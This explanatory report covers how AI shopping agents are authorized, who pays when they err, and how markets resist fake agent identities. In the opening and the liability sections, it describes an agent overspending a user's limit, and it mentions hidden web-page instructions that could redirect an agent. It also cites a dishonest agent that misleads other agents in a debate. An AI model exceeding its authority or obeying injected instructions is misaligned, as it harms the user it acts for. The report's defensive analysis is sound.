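3. **The fan signs a delegation token.** It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes. It can also state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether the fan has revoked it.
4. **The agent presents the tokens** to the ticket seller.

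Suppose the fan allows the agent to buy two tickets for no more than $300 in total, by midnight on Friday. On Thursday, the agent tries to buy two for $420. The seller confirms that the ID token and agent token are valid, that the fan signed the delegation token, that it names this agent, and that nothing has expired or been revoked. These checks all succeed, and the seller finds that the order is $120 over the limit only by comparing it with the fan's permission. The seller should then refuse the order or ask the fan to approve it.

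A computer can easily compare $420 with $300, but an instruction to find "good seats" is much harder to check. South and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on rules about resources, such as which accounts, files or websites an agent can use. Ordinary software can enforce these rules even if an attacker has misled the AI model. Users could still write their instructions in plain language, which a language model would translate into formal rules for them to review. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent use the files for one project but not its financial folders, and the resulting rule blocks a folder named "financials2023".

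The review is a weak safeguard because users can miss translation errors. Asking users to approve each unusual action has a similar weakness, since people who get too many requests start accepting them without reading them.

The paper also covers agents that delegate work to other agents. A project management agent might ask an accounting agent for financial data and send a description of its own permission. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This would extend the chain to sub-agents, if the accounting agent keeps to what it agreed.

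Spending limits are harder to pass on. If the shopping agent gives three sub-agents the same $300 permission, each can show a valid token, and together they can spend $900. One agent could also overspend by using the same token at three websites. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the payment company is the obvious candidate because it handles the money.

The design weakens privacy because an OpenID provider takes part in every login, so it can follow a person's agents from one service to another. South and colleagues suggest signed credentials that the user keeps and shows directly to a website, revealing only the necessary facts. These reduce the tracking, but providers have less experience replacing and revoking them on a large scale.

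### When the agent overspends

Suppose the seller skips the last check and sells the tickets for $420. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, found no law anywhere as of November 2026 that settles who is liable when an agent buys on its own. Liability depends mostly on how the fan paid.

| Payment method | Who probably bears the loss in the United States |
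|---|---|
| Visa card, through an agent provider registered with Visa | The fan under Visa's rules, but the seller if the fan wins a dispute about the order |
| Card details entered at an ordinary checkout | The seller, if the fan wins a dispute |
| Transfer from a personal bank account | The fan |
| Transfer from a business account | The business, if its bank followed the agreed security procedure |
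| American Express card, under planned protection | American Express, if the claim qualifies |
| Digital dollars through x402 | The fan |

Visa has the most explicit rules. It released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Under the October 24 edition, as Chargeflow describes it, a registered provider must check the cardholder's identity and consent, put an expiry date on the instructions and buy only within the cardholder's criteria. But the cardholder is responsible for anything the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. In this case the provider broke Visa's rule and Visa can remove it from the program, but the fan still owes the $120.

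The fan can still dispute the charge, because Visa has set no separate procedure for agents. If the fan reports the payment as fraudulent, the card issuer typically bears the loss on a purchase that went through Visa's agent program. If the fan accepts that the agent placed the order but complains about the price, the seller bears the loss unless the order matched what the fan had authorized. A record of the $300 limit would help the fan.

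Outside such a program, sellers can normally shift fraud losses to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, an online check of the cardholder. The issuer examines up to 150 details, such as the buyer's device and location. *The payment infrastructure layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains why this check tends to fail for agents. An agent running in a data center looks suspicious, so the issuer sends a code by text message, which the agent cannot receive. The seller also loses the browsing history it would normally use to show that a customer chose the product.

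Disputes can cost a seller more than the refunds. In the United States and several other regions, Visa's monitoring program generally applies to merchants whose fraud reports and disputes number at least 1,500 a month and equal at least 1.5 percent of sales. In one of Chargeflow's invented scenarios, 0.6 percent of ordinary orders and 6 percent of agent orders lead to disputes. At those rates, a merchant would reach 1.5 percent once agents placed one order in six. Chargeflow found no public figure for the dispute rate of agent orders.

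The consumer has less protection with a bank transfer. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that US rules presume a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent access to the account, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. FBT Gibbons reads the rules similarly but is less certain, and points out that no regulator has addressed the question. With x402, the fan has no right to reverse the payment. Companies that issue digital dollars can often freeze them, but usually do so only at the request of a court or government.

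On April 14, 2026, American Express announced that it plans to cover mistakes made by AI agents. The protection would apply to purchases where a registered agent has sent the company the customer's approved instructions. Under American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the purchase must differ from those instructions, and the customer must first try to return it if possible. A fan who set a $300 limit for tickets would have a good claim if the agent spent more, while one who asked for "really nice" seats might have none. The terms do not specify whether American Express would try to recover the money from the seller or the agent's provider.

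Mastercard's public rules do not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce standards* leaves open whether the retailer, the developer or the customer should pay for an agent's mistake.

The fan may also have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled question, one to be decided case by case, based on what the user requested, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Large sellers can require the provider by contract to cover their losses, but small sellers seldom have the bargaining power to do so.

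### Purchases within the limit

An agent can keep to its budget and still buy the wrong thing. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* describes an agent that may spend up to $500 on travel and books a flight its user did not want. In Goodwin's version, the flight meets every stated condition but allows one hour to clear customs, collect the bags and check them in again. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorizing an agent to spend money does not authorize it to make judgments.

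The bank that handles such a dispute may know what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Bankers discussed this problem in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). A signed permission would give the bank the shopper's instructions, but it would not show whether a one-hour connection was a reasonable choice.

One solution is to make the person approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for a limited group of US subscribers on November 13, 2026, does this with a biometric check such as Face ID. According to Chargeflow, the approval covers the seller, items, amount and delivery details, and the wallet requires a new approval if an important detail changes. This would have stopped the $420 order, but a fan who has to approve every purchase cannot leave the agent to buy tickets overnight. Under OpenAI's terms, the company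 does not fund refunds unless the law requires it.

### Older law and new proposals

Courts have long experience with human agents, and under the doctrine of apparent authority they can hold a principal responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would have believed the agent had permission. A buyer who privately tells an employee to spend no more than $300 may therefore owe a seller $420 if the employee agrees to that price.

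South and colleagues argue that their tokens would reduce the need for this doctrine, because the seller could check the permission instead of judging by appearances. The tokens could also weaken the seller's position, because a seller who has received one with a $300 limit can hardly claim to have believed that the agent was allowed to spend $420. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, may have a similar effect. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one misses an error by not following it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of the error. How courts will apply either rule to AI agents is uncertain.

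In a better-known ruling, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it. Air Canada was both the operator and the principal, and its identity was known. The ruling is less helpful when a customer uses one company's agent to buy from another company.

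The European Union is considering the first rules written for shopping agents. The European Commission published them on November 11 in its proposed Digital Fairness Act, announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would let consumers choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet set conditions (such as a maximum price), or none. An agent's provider would have to disclose a conflict of interest and get the consumer's confirmation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the maximum fine would be 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the proposal does not specify who pays for a disputed card purchase. In Britain, a Treasury consultation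 on agent payments closed on October 6, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

### When the principal does not exist

All these rules assume that the fan is real. The proposal by South and colleagues allows stronger identification, but a user's identity can rest on something as simple as an email account. The fraudster behind Sam, the Federal Reserve's fictitious copywriter, could open an email account in Sam's name, register an agent and sign a delegation token. Every signature would be valid, but a victim who traced the agent back to its user would find a post office box instead of a real person.

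If Sam has a credit card, the ticket seller may not notice the problem. The issuer pays the seller and then tries to collect from Sam. Visa's rule makes the cardholder responsible for the agent, but the issuer can't enforce that rule against an invented person. The issuer therefore bears the loss, as in any other bust-out.

Some victims have no card issuer to absorb their losses. If Sam's agent sells tickets instead of buying them, it can collect digital dollars from hundreds of fans and deliver nothing. An agent can also cause harm that exceeds the value of a purchase, for example by leaking a customer's data, and paying by card does not guarantee compensation for that harm.

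The principal can also be a shell company, which legally exists but has few assets and little or no real business. It may be a better disguise than Sam, because nothing in its registration has to be false. The company will pass a check that it exists, so the seller also has to find out who controls it and whether it can pay.

Governments differ in how much they help establish who controls a company. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from a requirement to report their owners to the government. Britain has required new company directors to verify their identities since November 2025, though a verified director may still be a stand-in paid to lend their name.

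A Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that financial firms use to identify companies across borders. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the organizations that issue these codes and check each company's details against official records. A newer version, the vLEI, is a digitally signed credential. GLEIF authorizes an issuer, the issuer signs a credential for the company, and further credentials identify people who may act for it, such as its finance director. If the finance director signed an agent's permission with such a credential, a seller could trace the agent to the company and to someone with authority there. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF is among the organizations developing such checks for agents.

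This would help in the earlier example of a $50,000 payment to a look-alike supplier, because the attacker could not present the real supplier's credential. It would do less against a shell company, which can obtain its own valid code. GLEIF's ownership data records parent companies that include the business in their accounts, not necessarily the individuals who ultimately own it. The credential also does not show that the company has any money.

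### Know Your Agent

Identity firms now offer "Know Your Agent" checks, which cover the principal and the agent together and are modeled on banks' "know your customer" checks. *AI Agent Identity Verification* (Burrows, 2026) describes Experian's version, Agent Trust. It verifies the person and the payment card, links the person to the agent, records what the person has authorized and assesses the risk of each transaction. Other businesses can then receive the results as "trust signals" instead of repeating every check.

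Burrows lists synthetic identity fraud among the risks and says the first step checks for signs of it. This check directly addresses the case of Sam's agent, and a credit bureau has more relevant data than most ticket sellers. But Experian sells the product, and the article gives no detection rate or number of false alarms.

A synthetic borrower also builds up credibility in a bureau's own records. If the identity check relied heavily on credit history, a synthetic identity with two years of punctual payments could pass. It would then benefit from the proposed light treatment of low-risk transactions, and every business that accepted the bureau's reusable signal would repeat the mistake. The sham companies in the 2013 ring exploited a similar arrangement, in which lenders relied on what those companies reported to the bureaus. To limit the damage, the bureau would need a way to withdraw a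 signal and notify everyone who had used it.

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, uses the same name for a broader approach and argues that no single product can provide it. He says a service should check who runs the agent and what the person allowed, but should also limit the action through spending caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. Loosemore is a founding partner of Public Digital, a consultancy, so he too has a commercial interest in organizations preparing for agents. His case for limiting the action is still persuasive, because some agents operate the customer's own browser or phone, and a website may be unable to tell them from the customer. The limits work even if the website never learns that an agent was involved.

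### Protection without a name

The simplest way to pay a victim without finding the principal is to collect a deposit beforehand. This works even if Sam is the principal, as long as the deposit covers the loss. It can also avoid the lenders' difficulty in telling fraud from honest failure. If the deposit pays for any order above the signed limit, its holder only has to compare the order with the limit, not decide whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. In the ticket example, the fan would receive $120 from the provider's deposit.

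That rule doesn't help with the one-hour connection, where someone has to judge whether the agent chose reasonably. Deposits also encourage false claims. An operator's rival could pose as a dissatisfied customer, and a deposit holder who paid claims without checking them would punish honest agents. The holder must be trustworthy too, since a fake company could collect deposits and disappear.

Insurance ties up less money than a deposit. Suppose one honest agent in a thousand causes a $10,000 loss each year. A deposit covering the full $10,000 costs each operator $500 a year in lost interest at 5 percent, while the average loss per agent is $10 a year. An insurer could charge several times that average and still be cheaper.

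If an insurer compensated victims of deliberate fraud, a fraudster would gladly pay $50 for a policy that made customers trust the agent, then steal $10,000 from them. The insurer could refuse to cover deliberate fraud, but that would leave victims unprotected when they most need it. If it does cover fraud, it has to identify its clients or ask them for collateral. Insurance would still be useful, because one insurer could make a thorough check that thousands of ticket sellers could not afford, and only the insurer would need the client's name.

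Chargeflow warns that existing guarantees for merchants often cover only fraud claims, whereas many disputes over agents' purchases concern a wrong item or price. Even when a guarantee covers the loss, Visa and Mastercard still count the dispute against the merchant.

Reversible actions reduce the need for compensation. A ticket seller could issue tickets that stay inactive for 24 hours, during which the fan can cancel. If the fan cancels, the seller takes back the seats and refunds the money. This works poorly for goods that the buyer consumes at once, such as data, and for tickets sold on the day of the concert. It also lets scalpers reserve tickets for free and cancel those they can't resell, so the seller might need to charge a small cancellation fee.

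The payment and the delivery should become final at about the same time. A seller who delivers immediately while the buyer can still reverse the payment takes the same risk as a bank that restores a fraudster's credit before his check clears. With x402, the buyer bears the risk, because the payment is final even if nothing arrives.

Spending caps limit losses in advance. Building a cap into the means of payment is safer than relying on the agent to obey an instruction. FBT Gibbons describes a payment token from Stripe and OpenAI that works only for one seller and one total. If the fan had approved a total of $300, the agent could not have used that token for a $420 order, even if hidden instructions on a web page had told it to.

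A cap does not show whether a purchase was sensible, and a low cap excludes honest agents from large transactions. A cap on each agent also does not limit the total loss from a principal who runs many. If a seller lets each unknown agent run up $100 in unpaid orders, a principal with fifty agents can cost the seller $5,000.

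## Counting separate parties when copies are cheap

A cap on each customer's unpaid orders works only if the seller can tell its customers apart. Many other market rules depend on counting separate parties. In a Sybil attack, one party defeats such rules by using many false identities to gain influence or trust meant for many parties. The attack is older than AI agents, but agents make it easier because each false identity can shop, write reviews and bargain without a person operating it.

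### Where the count matters

| Activity | Who should count as separate | What one party gains by posing as fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Voters | Fifty votes |
| Product rating | Customers who used the product | Control of the average |
| One-per-customer discount | Customers | Fifty discounts |
| Request for competing bids | Bidders | The appearance of competition |
| Credit for new customers | Borrowers | Fifty credit limits |
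| Prepaid purchase with no limit | Nobody | Nothing |

A company that sells weather data and collects payment before each download earns the same from one customer with fifty agents as from fifty customers with one agent each, so it has no reason to ask who is behind them. A ticket seller also collects payment in advance, but it limits each customer to four tickets, so it has to count the separate customers behind the agents.

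Lenders try to keep one file per person, so a second file for the same borrower is a warning sign. But an honest company may run a thousand agents, and it deceives nobody as long as the market treats them as one customer. Two agents with different models, keys and writing styles may also belong to the same buyer. A market needs to know whether agents are independent, meaning that no single party directs them in the decision being counted.

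The number of separate parties can change from one decision to the next. A travel agency's fifty AI agents count as fifty independent buyers if each books a flight that a different client chose. If the agency then has all fifty praise a hotel that pays it a commission, they count as one reviewer.

Even agents with separate principals may not provide independent evidence. If fifty customers' agents run on the same model and read the same product page, they may all make the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that businesses in open markets cannot observe how much agents rely on the same models. Shared models do not matter for enforcing a ticket limit, but a buyer who reads fifty matching reviews from such agents may learn little more than from one.

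### A manufactured reputation

The same report, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, gives an example of a Sybil attack on a reputation system. A buyer's agent meets an unfamiliar seller's agent, D, and looks up its record. D's operator has registered three more agents, A, B and C, which report good experiences with D and vouch for one another. D appears to have several satisfied customers, so the buyer's agent goes ahead. If a real customer has left a warning, the false praise outweighs it.

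To see how the remedy would work, suppose D has cheated all five of its real customers, who each rated it 0 out of 100, and its operator has added 95 identities that each rated it 100.

| How the reputation system treats the ratings | D's average |
|---|---|
| Counts every identity | 95 |
| Counts each principal once | 17 |
| Counts each principal once and excludes D's own | 0 |

The last row depends on the link to a verified principal that *Risks and Controls* recommends. If the operator can make the 95 identities appear to have 95 different principals, the average goes back up to 95.

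Asking reviewers to declare a payment has not solved the problem. On the Base blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 percent of ratings with a declared proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry accepts these declarations without checking that the money reached the rated agent. *Risks and Controls* found no reputation system in use that adequately resists Sybil attacks.

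### The Moltbook count

Wiz counted 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. This is a rare measurement of how many agents can belong to one party. *Risks and Controls* cites the count as evidence of fabricated identities, but the average of 88 agents per owner is misleading.

Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the database, had registered many of the accounts himself. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that he created 500,000 with a single agent, while *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) puts the number at 1 million. It is unclear how many of these were among the 1.5 million, so the table shows the possible effect.

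| Nagli's accounts in the total | Remaining agents | Average per owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 88 |
| 500,000 | 1 million | 59 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 29 |

The number of owners is also uncertain. One person could have had several accounts, and each agent's record contained a token for claiming ownership, which suggests that some agents may never have had an owner. People could also post while pretending to be agents, so the figure of 1.5 million was not a reliable count of working software.

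The episode does show that a public total means little when registration is free and unlimited. One researcher could account for between a third and two-thirds of the network's apparent population. Owning 29 agents becomes deceptive if they all vote for their owner's posts and readers take the votes for separate opinions. Counting votes by owner would therefore measure Sybil attacks better than counting agents per owner, but Wiz did not publish a count of votes by owner.

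### Douceur's result

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave the problem its name and explained why it is so hard to avoid. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, was studying peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on three computers in case one fails or its operator cheats, but the extra copies are useless if the three computers are really one.

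In Douceur's model, participants communicate only by sending messages through a shared network. Every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, and nobody can block the network by flooding it. Participants can use digital signatures, so no one can steal another's identity. Each honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several. Defense is easier under these conditions than on the real internet, so an attack that works in the model should also work there.

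Without a trusted authority, a participant can accept identities in only two ways. It can set them tasks that one computer could not do for several identities at once, or it can rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four limits on these methods.

| How the participant accepts identities | What dishonest participants can do |
|---|---|
| Tests them all at the same moment | One with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities |
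| Tests them at different times | One can present any number, reusing the same resources for each |
| Accepts any identity that q others vouch for | A group can present any number once it has q accepted identities |
| Relies on q vouchers, when honest participants run their tests at different times | Even a weak one can present about as many identities as there are honest participants divided by q |

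Suppose the ticket seller asks every agent to solve a puzzle within one minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for a fan's old laptop, so a buyer who rents fifty times as much computing power can solve fifty in that minute. If agents can instead register at any time during the week before the sale, one old laptop can solve 10,080 puzzles, one after another.

Testing could work only if all participants had nearly equal resources and everyone tested all identities simultaneously. If participants also relied on vouching, each identity would need more vouchers than there were dishonest participants. Douceur concluded that no large network could meet these conditions. Online markets are even further from meeting them, because customers arrive at different times and some can rent a data center. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* likewise concluded that only a central authority had so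 far stopped people from voting online under several identities.

The result shows that false identities are possible, but not that they are profitable, so a puzzle may still be enough to protect something of little value. An authority can solve the problem only if it ensures that each party gets only one identity, which a domain registry, for example, does not do.

A system can also depend on an authority that is easy to overlook. Douceur described a storage network that relied on the organizations that allocate internet addresses, because it identified computers partly by those addresses, even though it seemed to have no central authority. A proposed privacy feature, unrelated to storage, would have weakened the network's protection by letting computers change addresses more freely. A market that counts agents by phone number or payment card likewise depends on phone companies or banks,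 which can change their own rules.

### One credential per person

The most direct response is to appoint an authority that gives each person a single root credential, from which all their agents derive permission. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. The two main requirements are that an issuer aim to give each person no more than one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the websites be able to link a person's activity across sites.

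A website must recognize someone who returns for more tickets without being able to identify that person. One solution is for the person's device to compute a pseudonym from the website's name and a secret in the credential. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at the ticket seller but a different one at a bookshop, so the two businesses cannot match the pseudonyms. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential.

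To use this with agents, a fan would sign a permission for each one. If the fan sent fifty agents to the sale, all fifty would present the same pseudonym, and the seller would allow them four tickets in total. The fan could still use a thousand agents for other work.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a variation in which a government checks people's identities and each website receives a limited number of anonymous tokens per person in a given period. This is meant to answer two old objections to a central authority: that no single issuer is trusted worldwide, and that people don't want to give websites sensitive information. A government already has the information, and the websites never receive it. However, a ticket seller with customers in many countries would have to decide which governments' tokens to accept.

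Accepting several issuers makes the count less accurate. If a fan can get one credential from a government and another from a private company, the seller sees two pseudonyms that it cannot connect. With three issuers, the fan could buy twelve tickets. A dishonest employee at an issuer could do more damage by creating credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy protections would make this hard for anyone outside the issuer to notice.

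Other designs give up some privacy to make common control visible. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places a record for each verified user on a blockchain and links the records of the user's agents to it. Anyone can then see that two agents belong to the same user without knowing the user's name. But anyone can also follow that user's agents from one business to another, and a single purchase that reveals the name would link all of the agents to it.

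Personhood credentials are also a poor way to count companies. Two employees of one company have two credentials, while someone who manages two unrelated businesses has only one. A market operator who wants to compare independent bids needs to know who owns the bidders, and checking that each bidder's representative is a different person does not reveal the owners.

#### World's credentials for agents

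World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, already offers a credential of this kind for agents. It scans people's irises and gives each person one World ID. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, a set of tools for delegating a World ID to agents. An agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with the x402 payment system.

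World later demonstrated the tools by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500, and nobody could get extra hats by creating more agents.

The demonstration shows that agents can use such a credential to buy something in a real shop. It is weak evidence that the limit would survive a serious attack, since few people would try hard to get a second hat. World has since moved into uses where fraud is more profitable. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World launched tools for banks in October, including checks on AI agents. Such a check would make it much harder for one fraudster to pose as 7,000 borrowers to a lender, provided the issuer had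 not given credentials to invented people.

### A limit on what false identities can take

A market that cannot count the parties may still be able to limit how much they take in total. AgentValve (Zhang et al., October 2026) does this with a network of trust between agents. Each link has a capacity, in dollars or another currency, that limits how much one agent can put at risk by trusting another.

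Suppose buyer E wants to pay seller C $5. They have never dealt with each other, but E has a link to B, and B has a link to C. A program on a blockchain checks that both links have at least $5 of unused capacity. It then sends the money and reserves $5 on each link, so that another payment cannot rely on the same trust at the same time. The buyer's feedback determines what happens next.

| E's feedback | The $5 reserved on each link | The direct link from E to C |
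|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | Grows by $5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Becomes available again | Does not change |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | Does not change |

The capacity is meant to limit how many buyers one seller can cheat. It is not a deposit, so a cheated buyer gets nothing back. In one of the paper's examples, two honest agents each have a link worth 10 to a dishonest agent. That agent creates four false identities and gives them links worth 1,000 to one another. Every payment from an honest agent still has to cross one of the two original links, so the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at once.

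Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links built from Ethereum transactions. They designated five parts of the network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 false identities to each. Two simpler rules set payment limits, one according to all positive ratings and the other according to all reported sales. Under both, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities, reaching 10,000 times the original limit. With AgentValve, the amount at risk never exceeded the original limit.

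This outcome follows from the paper's proof, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The test did not vary how much trust honest agents place in dishonest ones, the factor that matters most in practice.

The protection can also block payments by honest agents. In a sample of 100 payments across the Ethereum network, AgentValve allowed only 50 even under its loosest settings. Of the rest, 44 failed because the network had too little trust capacity, and 6 failed because of limits on the length and number of routes. In an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, all 100 went through. This suggests AgentValve would work better in a mature market, provided honest agents are as well connected as the simulation assumes.

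Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a concert ticket but is 6 to 30 times the median payment of $0.007 in Srivastava and Paul's data.

AgentValve is also vulnerable to a kind of bust-out. A new seller can pay a nonrefundable $50 fee to receive $50 of capacity from one of the trusted participants that start the network. If it serves ten buyers honestly at $50 each and they all leave positive feedback, its incoming capacity grows to $550. It can then accept up to $550 in new orders and deliver nothing. Extra identities would not have increased the capacity it earned from those ten sales.

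Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to total losses over time. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A malicious buyer can also reserve capacity and let the deadline pass, which blocks honest payments until then.

Starting from trusted participants makes the system less decentralized than it may appear, but some such starting point is unavoidable. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric function scores everyone from the pattern of links alone, so if an attacker copies the entire network, the fake identities get the same scores as the originals. Starting from particular trusted participants distinguishes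 the originals from the copies, because the trusted participants have no links to the copied network.

AgentValve would not help the ticket seller much. It limits how much a group of sellers can steal from buyers, but a scalper with fifty agents pays in full. Related systems have applied the same idea to voting by limiting how many votes can pass through each link of trust. This restricts the influence of false voters but doesn't establish how many voters are real.

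### A price on each identity

Many websites try to discourage false identities by requiring something that costs money for each one, such as a phone number. This works only if an attacker has to buy a new one for every identity. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when several identities can share one purchase.

Let K be the price of a phone number, m the number of accounts it can verify, and c any other cost of creating an account. If each account needs its own number, g accounts cost

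g × (K + c).

If they can share numbers, the cost is

K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c.

Suppose a number costs $1, other costs are 10 cents per account, and a buyer wants fifty accounts.

| Price of a number | Fifty accounts with one number each | Fifty accounts with five per number |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $55 | $15 |
| $2 | $105 | $25 |

A seller who assumes that every account needs its own $1 phone number overestimates the buyer's cost by a factor of 3.7. Using published phone verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high. They also cite research on Google accounts in which 58 percent of abusive accounts used a number shared by at least five accounts.

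Raising the price of a phone number can burden honest customers more than cheats. In the example, a $2 number costs an honest customer an extra dollar, while the buyer with fifty accounts pays an extra 20 cents per account. Allowing only one account per number is more effective. It raises the buyer's cost from $15 to $55 and adds no cost for a customer with one account and their own number, though it would exclude relatives who share a phone.

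To make attacks expensive, Tor, a volunteer network that hides people's internet activity, limits how many relays (the computers that pass on its traffic) can share one internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. According to Maleki and colleagues' model, this made it 8 to 72 percent cheaper to gain control of a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden websites. The effect is larger when addresses are expensive compared with relays.

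Even with one number per account, the price is far too low to deter resellers in the ticket sale. If each ticket can be resold at a profit of $100, fifty accounts bring in $20,000 and cost $55. An account would have to cost $400 to remove the profit, and no ordinary fan would pay that. Charging for accounts is more useful against fake ratings that are each worth a few cents.

Some markets can avoid the problem by making extra identities worthless. A shareholder who splits 1,000 shares among fifty accounts still has 1,000 votes, and a lender that bases each credit limit on a deposit neither gains nor loses when a borrower splits the deposit. These rules give more influence or credit to people with more money, so they suit a company better than an election or a sale meant to give every fan an equal chance.

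### Rented credentials and recruited people

Even a perfect system of one credential per person cannot stop people from letting others use theirs. Paid piggybacking is a precedent from the credit market. Agents make renting a credential easier, because the owner only has to approve the renter's agent once.

Whether someone will rent credentials depends on what each one is worth. Suppose a person will lend theirs for $20.

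| What the renter gains from one more identity | Profit after paying $20 |
|---|---|
| A $5 discount | A loss of $15 |
| Four tickets with a resale profit of $100 each | $380 |
| A $15,000 bust-out | $14,980 |

A personhood credential therefore raises the price of a false identity from almost nothing to the cost of getting a real person to cooperate. That is enough to protect many discounts and ratings, but not tickets to a popular concert. It also helps lenders, because a rented identity belongs to someone they can find. That person may have no money, but can be held responsible for the debt and may reveal who paid for the credential.

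Punishing the owner would make renting more expensive. A ticket seller that discovers a rental can ban the pseudonym, which is harder for the owner to replace than a key. An owner who expects a one-in-four chance of losing $200 worth of future concerts should charge at least $50. But an owner who never goes to concerts loses nothing. A ban from every participating website would be a stronger deterrent, but the websites would have to link the person's pseudonyms, which the credential is supposed to prevent. It would also severely punish someone whose credential had been stolen.

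A biometric check at each purchase stops a thief from using the credential, but a willing owner can pass the check for a scalper. The ticket seller would do better to repeat the check at the concert. If the person whose credential bought the tickets has to attend, a scalper cannot resell all four to strangers. This would also stop an honest fan from giving the tickets away, unless the seller allows returns or supervised transfers.

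Recruited people are harder to exclude because they may meet every condition. *Risks and Controls* compares false agents to teams of hired workers who write fake reviews for online shops. Each worker is a real person and could have a valid credential, a separate account and even a receipt for the product. But the reviews are not independent, because one party decided their content. Evidence of that party's role has to come from elsewhere, such as payments to the reviewers or unusual similarities in their writing.

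An attacker can also influence other people's agents without recruiting their owners. *Risks and Controls* describes research in which one persuasive, dishonest agent joined a group debate, reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and led more than 30 percent of the group toward a false answer. Checking the agents' principals would not have revealed a problem, since each misled agent could have had a separate, honest principal. A market that asks several agents for their judgment can reduce this risk by collecting every answer before the agents see one another's.

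## Honest newcomers who are wrongly suspected

A check that stops one buyer from posing as fifty will sometimes also stop honest buyers whose agents look alike. Lenders have a similar problem with honest applicants who have little credit history. Even an accurate detector can flag more honest people than fraudsters, because far more people are honest.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a lender receives one million applications, and 0.5 percent come from synthetic identities, the low end of SentiLink's range. The lender's detector flags 80 percent of the synthetic applicants and 1 percent of the honest ones.

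- **Correct flags:** 5,000 synthetic applicants × 80% = 4,000
- **Wrong flags:** 995,000 honest applicants × 1% = 9,950

Only 29 percent of the 13,950 flags are right. If p is the share of synthetic applicants, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of honest applicants it flags, the share of flags that are right is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The table uses the same detector throughout and changes only p.

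| Share of applicants who are synthetic | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 20% | 160,000 | 8,000 | 95% |

Half of this detector's flags are right when about 1.2 percent of applicants are synthetic. Lenders have estimates of how many of their applicants are synthetic, but nobody knows what share of AI agents are false, and it probably varies widely between a free registry and a shop that takes payment. A vendor could test the detector on a sample in which half the agents were false and truthfully report that 99 percent of its flags were right. At a shop with few false agents, most of its flags might be wrong.

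Counting flags does not reveal the true share, because the 13,950 flags could also come from a million honest applicants and a detector that wrongly flags 1.4 percent of them. To estimate the share of correct flags, a ticket seller would have to investigate a random sample of flagged agents. A sample of 400 would give an estimate to within about five percentage points, provided investigators could tell which agents were false. Until the seller has done that, it has good reason to ask flagged agents for more evidence but little reason to refuse their orders.

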